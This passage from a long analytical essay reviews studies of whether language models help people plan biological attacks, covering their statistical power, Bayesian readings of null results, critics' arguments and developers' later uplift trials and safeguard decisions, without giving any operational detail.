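Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He compares the biologists' results to flipping five coins and getting tails every time, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same biologists did all five tasks. If the more able ones happened to land in the group with the model, all five results would tilt the same way. He also highlights one late-stage task on which 4 of 25 biologists with the model reached the 8-point level, against 1 of 25 without it. But if five of the 50 biologists would have reached that level with or without the model, random assignment would put at least four of them in the model group about 17% of the time.

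The Bonferroni correction also has some justification. OpenAI measured five outcomes, and its report doesn't mention any advance commitment to treat accuracy as the deciding one. Three of the five showed no clear effect. Setting those three aside after seeing the results and testing only accuracy is a mild version of what the correction guards against, and this applies to the calculation in OpenAI's footnote too. But Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do here because the same people produced all the scores.

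OpenAI itself made perhaps the best argument against its choice to correct for multiple comparisons. It wrote that standard statistical methods mostly protect against false positives, but that in a test for dangerous abilities a false negative may do far more harm. It used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and so detect one more easily, but the correction more than cancelled that advantage. Marcus proposed a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers commit to beforehand, which would satisfy both sides.

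The correction could "hide" an effect only from people who skipped the report's discussion section, which says that the refusal-free GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats. A forum post was still titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its author noted that the sample was too small to detect small effects and later added Marcus's criticism. A statistically significant result would not have settled how dangerous the effect was, because OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in these scores would mean a meaningful increase in risk.

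### What size of effect the studies could detect

The power of a study depends on how many participants it has and how much their scores vary. To compare studies that use different scales, statisticians express effects in standard deviations, which measure how far a group's scores typically lie from its average. If a model raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect, the average person with the model would do better than about 79% of the people without it.

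For a comparison of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to limit the chance of missing a real effect to one in five.

With RAND's four internet-only teams and eight teams with a model, the formula gives about 1.7 standard deviations, and an exact calculation for such small groups gives 1.9. The average team with a model would have had to outscore at least 95% of the teams without one. A standard deviation in RAND's data is about 0.9 points, so a model would have had to raise the average plan from 3.5 to about 5 on the nine-point scale, a score that only two of the 15 plans reached.

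Mouton and colleagues give a lower figure, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. But they use a weaker standard, since 1.0 is the smallest observed difference that would have counted as significant. If the true effect were exactly 1.0, the study would miss it about half the time. They also write that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. This looks too low, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample required. Going from 1.0 to 0.22 would take about 20 times as many teams ((1.0/0.22)² ≈ 21), or around 250, and several hundred for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each team would work up to 240 hours, so nobody is likely to run a study that large.

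OpenAI's design was much more sensitive. With 25 people per group, the formula puts the smallest effect that a single comparison could reliably detect at about 0.8 standard deviations. The correction for multiple tests removes a good part of this advantage. If OpenAI corrected for 50 tests, the smallest detectable effect rises to between 1.1 and 1.2 standard deviations.

Both studies would usually have missed smaller effects. If a model truly raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, RAND would have found a significant difference about 7% of the time and OpenAI, without any correction, about 18% of the time. Such an effect might be harmless, or it might add up over the many stages of an attack. Looking back on this work in 2026, Gupta and colleagues list statistical power, recruiting participants and making tasks realistic among the known difficulties of uplift trials.

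### What a null result should do to belief

Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to give people an uplift of a certain size as to give them none, and then a study finds no significant effect. How far they should change their mind depends on how often the study would miss an effect of that size.

With 20% power, the study misses a real effect 80% of the time. If there is no effect, it correctly reports a null result 95% of the time. The two possibilities predict almost the same outcome, so hearing about that outcome says little about which of them is true. Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in a real effect:

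(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a real effect would lower that to 46% after this null result. A study with 80% power would miss a real effect only 20% of the time, so a null result from it would lower the chance to about 17%.

These two cases are close to the actual studies. RAND's design had about 22% power to detect a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations, while OpenAI's had about 80% before any correction. Correcting for 50 tests would cut the power of each OpenAI comparison to below 40%, and a null result on one of them would then lower a 50% credence in the effect only to about 39%. A stricter threshold for claiming an effect makes a null result weaker evidence against one, so people who defend the correction cannot also treat the null result as strong reassurance.

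This calculation uses only the finding that the result was not significant and ignores the scores themselves. In RAND's study, the teams with a model scored slightly lower than those without one. If the models had raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, such a result would be only about a quarter as likely as if they had no effect. A 50% credence in an effect of that size would therefore fall to about 20%, well below the 46% justified by the null result alone. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the twelve scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study's design was weak, but its result is evidence against a large benefit from the two chatbots it tested, both of which had safeguards.

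OpenAI's scores, by contrast, suggest an effect. The footnote probably refers to the biologists, since their difference was much larger than the other group's. If so, their results are at least twice as likely under an effect of 0.8 standard deviations as under no effect, which should raise a 50% credence in such an effect to at least two-thirds. That figure should be somewhat lower because OpenAI singled out total accuracy only in a footnote, after measuring four other things. Even so, a study widely described as finding nothing should have made people somewhat more confident that GPT-4 without refusals helped biologists with these tasks.

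The two results are compatible. RAND's participants used models that refused many of their questions, while OpenAI's biologists used one that answered. RAND's teams also had up to 80 hours per person to find the same information elsewhere, while OpenAI's participants had an afternoon. A chatbot that mainly saves time would show a larger benefit under OpenAI's conditions.

### Which claims the studies tested

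RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, and Meta tested one from 2024. Amodei and Anthropic had made only modest claims about how much the 2023 models could help, so null results from studies of this size are roughly what one would expect if they were right. The results did not settle Amodei's forecast for the models of 2025 and 2026. Less than two years after its null result, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's argument that newer models do increase the risk.

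The 2024 results are more relevant to the claim by Soice and colleagues, who inferred from a classroom exercise that chatbots could guide people without training to dangerous viruses. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice through ordinary searches. This weakens the claim that chatbots were giving people knowledge they couldn't otherwise get. It also suggests that the studies measured help with the wrong obstacle. If written information is already plentiful, an internet-only group can do fairly well on a written task, which leaves a model little room to improve on it. The harder part may be getting an experiment to work. Mouton and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. None of the three studies involved any laboratory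 work, so they didn't test whether a model helps with that part.

The warnings were also mainly about novices using models without working safeguards, and neither of the two studies that published their scores tested that combination. RAND's least experienced teams used models with safeguards and had no internet-only group for comparison. OpenAI's students had all taken at least one university biology course, and they used the version of GPT-4 that refused harmful requests. Meta's study included people without formal training, but Meta did not publish the number of teams, the scores or the state of the safeguards, so outsiders cannot judge what its result means. A later laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices models without safety classifiers.

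## How critics used the evidence against the warnings

Critics made four arguments against the 2023 warnings: there was no evidence for them, the information was already online, laboratory skill matters more than information, and the people giving the warnings stood to gain from them. The null results of 2024 made all four arguments seem stronger, although they were directly relevant only to the claim that the information was already online. The most detailed criticism of the evidence was published on 2 November 2023, twelve weeks before RAND announced its result.

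### Citations that led back to one exercise

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper, argues that some models likely to appear in the near future will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked that paper's citations on biological weapons. For each source, 1a3orn asked whether it showed that a model gives people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and whether it showed that a lack of such information is what stops them from making a weapon.

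1a3orn judged that none of the sources gave good evidence. Some were background papers about AI in chemistry, where human experts had built so many tools around the language model that it was hard to tell what the model contributed. Others came from the AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited both Anthropic's summary of its expert probing and a newspaper report of Amodei's Senate testimony, but the testimony repeats the company's findings, so both citations rest on the same unpublished results. The remaining sources were the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. The review included no experiments, described the risks as "still largely speculative" and cited the classroom exercise.

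Claims also became stronger as one paper cited another. Soice and colleagues reported on three groups of students who spent an hour collecting information. 1a3orn quotes a publication by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that cites this exercise to support an unqualified statement that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest known pathogens.

1a3orn showed that the public case for the warnings was thin in late 2023 and that the number of citations made it look stronger. This does not prove that the warnings were wrong, and 1a3orn does not say they were. The analysis also focused on one policy paper, which is a small sample. 1a3orn justified the choice by saying that AI policy specialists had praised the paper, but a commenter pointed out that the four specialists were among its authors. 1a3orn also checked the newer study by Gopal and colleagues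 and found that it too lacked an internet-only group.

1a3orn also complained that this kind of research could never have concluded that open models were safe. That is a little unfair, because an exercise without an internet-only group can still show that there was no uplift, even though it can't show that there was some. If the students had learned nothing useful in an hour with chatbots and search engines together, there would have been no success to credit to the chatbots.

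Several commenters replied that 1a3orn had misread the paper by Seger and colleagues, which did not recommend banning existing open models. They wrote in a footnote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and in their summary that current abilities arguably fall short of the critical threshold. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but answered that the paper recommends action now on the basis of dangers from models in the indefinite future. This answer has some force, since readers asked to act soon will reasonably want to know when to expect the danger.

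A biosecurity researcher replied instead that people in the field hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and that outsiders should allow for that. 1a3orn responded that an organisation that wants new laws based on secret information has to be above reproach in everything it does show, and should pay informed opponents to check its work. Secrecy explains why the evidence was missing but is not a substitute for it, because a specialist may have misinterpreted a secret example, as the biosecurity researcher acknowledged. Secrecy also did not rule out publishing a comparison, since RAND and OpenAI both released scores a few months later without the dangerous details.

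Gopal's team conceded the most. One member wrote in *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access*, a forum thread about their paper, that the paper's central claim was about future models and that the team had not made this clear enough. The same person thought it likely that Llama 2 already helped more than a search engine did, but was quite uncertain, and suggested that a controlled study like the one RAND was then running could help settle the question. The missing experiment was therefore already under way when 1a3orn's essay appeared. According to a 10 November comment in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum thread about the essay, RAND and Gryphon Scientific were writing up their results.

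### The comparison with a search engine

1a3orn's first question became part of a formal method in February 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper sets out six steps for assessing what an open-weight model adds to the risk that society already faces from closed models, web search and other tools. The steps are to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added, or marginal, risk, consider how easily society could add new defences, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

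They then checked seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They credited Gopal and colleagues with at least partly identifying a threat and discussing existing defences, but found the other four steps missing. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show an increased risk by itself.

The method can count for or against open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases, they found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws but a considerable one for sexual images made without a person's consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim. For biology, they concluded that existing research was insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was.

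A footnote in their paper goes further, citing the RAND and OpenAI studies as finding that language models do "not significantly increase" access to the information an attacker needs. That is correct if "significantly" is meant statistically. Many readers will take it to mean "by much", and OpenAI's results for biologists do not support that reading.

Gopal and colleagues had already given the usual reply to the marginal-risk argument, that a model saves effort even when it reveals nothing new. 1a3orn answered by rewriting their paragraph as a warning about Google search, set in an imaginary world where people had previously relied on printed journals. The parody is just as convincing as the original, and it shows that saved effort alone can't justify restricting a technology, or we would have had to restrict search engines too. The effect could still be real, because search engines may have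 made some attacks slightly easier and nobody ran a trial to find out.

The choice of baseline, the set of existing tools against which an analyst measures a new one, also poses a problem. If each of ten successive models adds two percentage points to what people could do with the tools before it, every release looks minor, but together they add 20 points. Comparing each model with the internet alone avoids this problem, but that gets harder as search engines build language models into their results, as one of 1a3orn's commenters noted in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, so their method can handle this if the analyst says which one is in use and tracks the total increase across models.

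*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* applied similar reasoning to the wider literature in December 2024. Its authors included Kapoor, Bommasani and researchers from the AI company Cohere, universities and a policy institute. It concluded that, compared with internet access, publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that somebody could plan and carry out a biological attack. It quoted a similar judgement from January 2024 by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

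The four studies in the paper's table are weak evidence for that conclusion. One is the classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. Two are the RAND and OpenAI studies, which could have detected only large effects. The fourth is a test of Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but no sample size. According to the caption, all the studies with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and in RAND's study the teams with a model did slightly worse. The table also shows that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies, so if its approach overlooked something, most of the evidence could be affected.

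A better-supported conclusion would have been that nobody had shown a meaningful increase. The difference matters because the paper's closing section opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the people giving the warnings. Whether their claim is extraordinary depends on what one already expects of language models. Someone from Gopal's team challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have almost no impact on pharmaceutical or general biological research within three to ten years, and argued that anyone who declined should explain why weapons work would be different. On this view, the extraordinary claim is that a tool that helps with most of biology will not help with weapons work.

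1a3orn answered that language models might speed up laboratory work in the same generic way as spreadsheets, and that speeding up everybody equally would probably be good for the world. So the two sides disagreed less about whether models would help than about whether helping attackers and everyone else equally would leave society worse off. Uplift studies can't settle the second question because they don't measure how much models help the people who develop vaccines or detect outbreaks.

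### Laboratory skill and organisation

Some critics think attackers fail for reasons other than poor planning, so even a large, well-run study that found an advantage in planning would not persuade them. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that biological weapons are less predictable than nuclear materials because they depend on living organisms, which evolve and react to handling and to their surroundings. They say workers have to learn to manage this through long trial and error, which makes skill in handling pathogens a greater barrier than obtaining them. They also object that language models leave out the social, political and organisational context in which people decide to develop such weapons. If the work were simple, they write, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

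According to a passage from RAND's report quoted in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (2024), a terrorism database lists 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.02%, although the report prints 0.0001%. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, and at least half killed nobody. These figures show that successful biological attacks are rare, but not why. Few people may have the skill, few may want to try, or would-be attackers may find guns and explosives more convenient. A chatbot would change the risk differently in each case.

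Walsh, writing in the *Bulletin* six months earlier, partly supports the argument about skill, since he agrees with RAND that a team's members probably matter more than whether they have a chatbot. But he cannot fairly be counted among the critics of the warnings, because most of his article argues against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive. He suggests that researchers study why plans failed as well as how they scored. Two plans can get the same low mark, one because of a mistake that a better chatbot would catch and the other because of an obstacle that no chatbot could remove.

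The main reply is that models may eventually teach some of the missing skill. In the thread about Gopal and colleagues' paper, a critic said that even scrambled eggs take a lot of practice, as he had found when teaching his children to cook. He also argued that someone able to follow a published laboratory method hardly needs a chatbot, while the average person couldn't carry out the method with or without one. The member of Gopal's team answered that future models would recommend ways to build skills, give laboratory tutorials and help interpret results. The critic's argument also leaves out people between these two extremes, such as a science graduate who can do some of the work but gets stuck. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* likewise says that the risk depends on whom the tools help most.

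Both sides have used the same figure for how many people already have the necessary skill and materials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates of about 30,000 people worldwide as evidence that the barriers are high. One of its two sources is 2022 Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the classroom paper. The title of that testimony warns of the spread of "agents as lethal as nuclear devices". Whether the number is reassuring depends on whether one is worried about untrained terrorists or about a single malicious person among the 30,000.

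Besides making the point about skill, Lentzos and colleagues claim that most or all of the information is already available on the internet to anyone with "above average search capabilities". That claim doesn't cover the roughly half of people who search no better than average, and a chatbot might help them most.

Using the skill argument alongside the null results also creates a tension. On the day of 1a3orn's essay, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to RAND's first report. He granted that a language model might save a little time over a search engine, but asked, "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" When RAND's second report came out in January, the news site DailyAI wrote that it had confirmed his assessment. The report confirmed at most his point about search engines. RAND's teams wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so their scores could not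 show whether he was right about laboratory skill. People who believe that skill is the real barrier have little reason to be reassured by a null result on planning, since they would have expected failure in the laboratory even if the models had improved the plans.

### Claims about motive

A separate accusation was that the warnings served somebody's interests. 1a3orn traced funding as well as citations, and found that much of the most relevant work came from people or organisations supported by Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement. The grants listed in the essay total about $11 million, most of it for two organisations that also do a lot of other work. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have paid for honest research that turned out to be poorly designed, or that it "got what they paid for and what they wanted", which was papers to cite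 in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie in between.

Others took up this part of the essay more enthusiastically than the part about citations. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, the commenter denyeverywhere called it far more important and argued that a foundation guilty of either bad oversight or deliberate propaganda didn't deserve support.

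The funding is documented, but it is weak evidence of intent. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that in a year and a half there he could not recall the foundation ever asking for work on a specific topic, apart from one project. 1a3orn had also cited a paper on the opposite side, which argues that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute where that paper's author was based, which is some evidence against the idea that the foundation wanted only alarming results.

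Another version of the accusation is that AI companies have a commercial motive for the warnings. Rules against releasing weights would benefit developers that keep their models closed, because they would remove competitors who give similar products away. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that some large laboratories restrict access because of concerns about competition as well as misuse, and they report the fear that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. Closed developers therefore have an interest in the warnings, but this does not show that they invented or exaggerated them.

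The critics had interests as well. LeCun worked for Meta, which released the Llama models. Kapoor and colleagues' paper had 25 authors, including people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, all of which had a stake in open models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had authors at Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models. But a suspicious reader can find a motive for any result after the fact. Such a reader could say that OpenAI reported at most a mild uplift because it wanted to keep selling GPT-4, but could have explained a large uplift by saying that it wanted rules to hold back competitors.

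Walsh treats the problem more usefully, as a question of how to organise research. He writes that a perceived conflict of interest will remain when companies pay for tests of their own products, but that independent researchers often can't get the unreleased or modified models that the best tests require. Only OpenAI could have given its biologists a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to demand comparison groups and outside checks, but it isn't evidence of how the comparison would come out. The studies of 2023 would have needed an internet-only group no matter who paid for them.

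### From "no detectable uplift" to "the warnings were false"

All of these arguments are compatible with future models being dangerous. Yet when studies found no detectable uplift from 2023 models, people often concluded that the warnings had been false. That conclusion follows only if the warnings were about the models tested. It is tempting because it resembles ordinary hypothesis testing, in which someone tests a claim and finds no evidence for it.

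The claim by Soice and colleagues was, so the null results count somewhat against it. Amodei's forecast was not. Suppose that someone gave his forecast for 2025 and 2026 a 40% chance of coming true. Suppose also that this person expected a small study of 2023 models to find nothing significant with a probability of 85% if the forecast was right and 95% if it was wrong. After a null result, the chance that the forecast is right becomes

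(0.40 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 37%.

The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar answer, because the result is almost equally likely under both possibilities. To make a strong case against the forecast, critics would have needed evidence about the trend, such as several generations of models that got better at everything else without becoming more useful for building biological weapons.

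A null result weakens some policy proposals more than others. It weakens the case for restricting models that are already public, and for emergency rules that would hold until better tests are ready. One commenter proposed such temporary rules to 1a3orn, who doubted that any regulator would ever relax them. A null result does much less to weaken the proposal that developers should test each new model before releasing its weights. Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues agree that a developer can't take back weights after release, so a government that waits for a positive result from an open model will get its evidence too late. But early rules burden people whether or not the danger ever arrives, so a null result on current models strengthens the case for choosing less burdensome precautions.

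In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety rules for the most powerful models. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill, he accepted in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That is roughly the right kind of evidence, but one comparison of people with and without GPT-4 provides only a single data point for such an analysis.

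Many examples of the slide are in the wording. The forum post about RAND's result was first titled "RAND doesn't believe current LLMs are helpful for bioweapons development", until a site moderator replaced the title with a narrower one. Commenters there noted that the models had their safeguards on, which made the result more relevant to chatbots behind a company's filters than to open-weight models, and that the next generation could produce a different result. DailyAI wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't tell readers anything they couldn't already find on Google, although RAND had not said which models it tested. The same article quotes Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap. In February 2025, the headline of The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025) was more definite than the article itself, which was by researchers in bioterrorism and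 health intelligence. They wrote, "Right now, we simply do not know" whether new AI systems make a tangible difference to an untrained person. Headlines in 2023 had also left out the conditions in Amodei's warning.

The people giving the warnings had partly encouraged critics to judge those warnings by tests of current models. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay complained that one of Gopal's co-authors had just claimed that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth by raising the risk of biological attacks. Because that claim was about a model people could already download, the critics' approach was understandable.

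The more careful critics distinguished evidence about existing models from predictions about future ones. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* says that its findings offer no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the possibility of increased risk "would be irresponsible". Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. Lentzos and colleagues asked readers to avoid both apathy and hyperbole, but they also forecast that AI in its existing form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. A supporter of open models told 1a3orn that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument", since AI was becoming useful for so many other things.

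Some of these critics later acted on the distinction. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. His team removed stand-ins for hazardous material from the training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), much as Soice and colleagues had proposed for biology papers. The resulting models were less able to produce harmful information and did about as well on most other tasks. After the SB 1047 veto, Newsom convened a working group that included three of Kapoor's co-authors, Bommasani, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho. They had written in February 2024 that the research was insufficient to judge the marginal risk. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).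 A California State Senate press release quotes its finding that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks from novices, including biological weapons risks, "has grown", even in the three months since the group's draft.

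## How the warners revised their claims as models improved

Most of the people and organisations behind the 2023 warnings repeated them in 2025 and 2026 in a different form. Developers now said they could not rule out dangers that earlier warnings had asserted or predicted. They no longer expected models to help complete beginners first. Some of the claims finally came with a comparison against people who had only the internet. The warners could have made these changes because they were following the evidence or because they wanted to protect their claims from refutation.

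### From forecasts to "cannot rule out"

The new wording is closely tied to company policy. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic's main biological threshold in 2025 covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether each new model needed this threshold's safeguards, and it sorted its tests by whether they could "rule out" or "rule in" the dangerous level of ability.

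In March 2025 Anthropic's red team reported that Claude had helped novices slightly with planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, which include filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the decision precautionary. Opus 4 had done so well on the tests that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people who have a basic science education.

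This is weaker than saying that Opus 4 was dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would pass a test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one would pass it half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 45%. Opus 4 had begun to pass such tests, so its results no longer gave strong reassurance, but they left open whether it was dangerous.

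OpenAI moved in the same direction. In January 2024 it wrote that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. By April 2025, according to the forum essay *How to solve AI biosecurity*, it considered its models close to "high" risk, the level at which they would substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. In July it treated a new system as having reached that level, again as a precaution. OpenAI could consistently believe that GPT-4 added little and that its successors might add a lot, so the essay isn't quite right to present the change as OpenAI reversing its own assessment.

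"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for switching on safeguards. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Filters also block some biologists' harmless questions by mistake. But if letting a dangerous question through could contribute to an epidemic, a developer shouldn't wait for proof that its model is dangerous.

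People learn much less from the claim as a statement about the world, because it is true whenever the tests are inconclusive, and tests can become inconclusive because models improve or because nobody writes harder ones. The default also changed over time. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would place its newest model above the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The burden of proof had moved from the people who said that models were dangerous to the people who said they were not. A large laboratory trial in which science graduates failed as often with the model as without it would be a good candidate for such evidence.

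In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight developers. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in adding its safeguards because the tests showed that the danger was plausible. They also point out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result creates extra work and delays. Some critics had suspected the opposite motive. Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing at four of the eight companies: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

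### Developers' own trials

In 2023 Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. By September 2025 it had run several trials comparing people who had basic internet resources with people who also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, reports that each group had eight to ten members and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, although two of them, OpenAI and Meta, had each published one in 2024.

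Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The groups were so small that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or larger, so a clear difference means that either the true effect was very large or chance exaggerated it.

Anthropic presents this as an update to RAND's null result and attributes the change to better models. It calls the two designs similar, but RAND's teams had seven weeks and models that refused many of their questions, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that answered their questions. Claude would probably have looked more useful under Anthropic's conditions even if models had not improved since 2023.

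It is also unclear how large an effect would have worried Anthropic. Ho and Berg found that the company had set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of the internet-only group, which Anthropic put at 25%. Meeting that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores are capped at 100%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether they are, because Anthropic had published neither the range nor the grading rubric. *AI and biological risk*, an online review of the evidence, concludes that leading models gave novices meaningful help but stayed below the thresholds set to indicate significant risk. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, so its decision depended more on judgement than on a number fixed in advance.

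Amodei later wrote that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He does not say which measurements he means. The planning trials can't support the claim by themselves because they only scored plans, and a plan that earns twice as many points is not necessarily twice as likely to work, since one remaining fatal mistake would still make it fail.

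Anthropic ran a later trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The company gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Six people had only the internet, ten also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Mythos Preview also produced five protocols by itself. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

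Protocols written by people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written by people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic writes that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. The company had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was more than twice that. The best protocol had two critical failures, so nobody produced one that would have worked.

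Accounts differ on the average score of people with only the internet. Some give 0.37, compared with 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview, which would be an uplift of about 1.7-fold. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's document, gives 0.27 for the internet-only group, which would raise the uplift to about 2.4-fold. Anthropic's chart also includes an internet-only group from an earlier trial, so 0.37 and 0.27 may be the scores of different groups.

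In that earlier trial, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those with its successor, Opus 4.6, which casts some doubt on the idea that the models improved steadily. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With about ten people in a group, the difference could also be due to chance.

All these trials involved written work. In 2024 Anthropic also ran a small pilot in a wet lab, where eight people carried out biological procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well. It suggests that tacit knowledge may therefore be less of an obstacle than many people believe, but concedes that the pilot was very small and the tasks fairly basic.

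The concession matters more than the suggestion because a model has little room to help with a task everybody can do, and such a task reveals little about how people would cope with a harder one. Even with four people in each group, the pilot could have reliably detected only an effect of about two standard deviations. It is weak evidence both for a sceptic who cites it as another null result and for a warner who cites it as proof that beginners can do laboratory work. Anthropic later co-sponsored a much larger laboratory study.

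Anthropic published both the pilot and the protocols that failed, which counts in its favour because a company that only wanted to defend its warning could have left them out.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic's other main evidence in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology experiments, many of them with images. The developers looked for practical questions that people could not answer with a web search. Virologists who had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them.

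Claude went from scoring below the experts on the test to scoring well above them within a year, and Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026. The test covers practical tips that specialists rarely write down, so these results weaken the tacit knowledge argument for such tips, but not for skill in handling instruments.

Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than the other common ones, many of which resemble science quizzes. They calculate that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that models already scored close to the maximum on most of the published ones. They remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any benchmark, because laboratory work is messier than answering questions. An attacker also needs equipment and hands-on skill, which neither benchmarks nor written trials test properly. But Ho and Berg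 suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues for taking the scores more seriously, because models that can solve practical problems will help anyone who works with viruses, including people who intend harm. It also objects that companies have begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists would fall below them, even though virologists are skilled enough to do serious damage.

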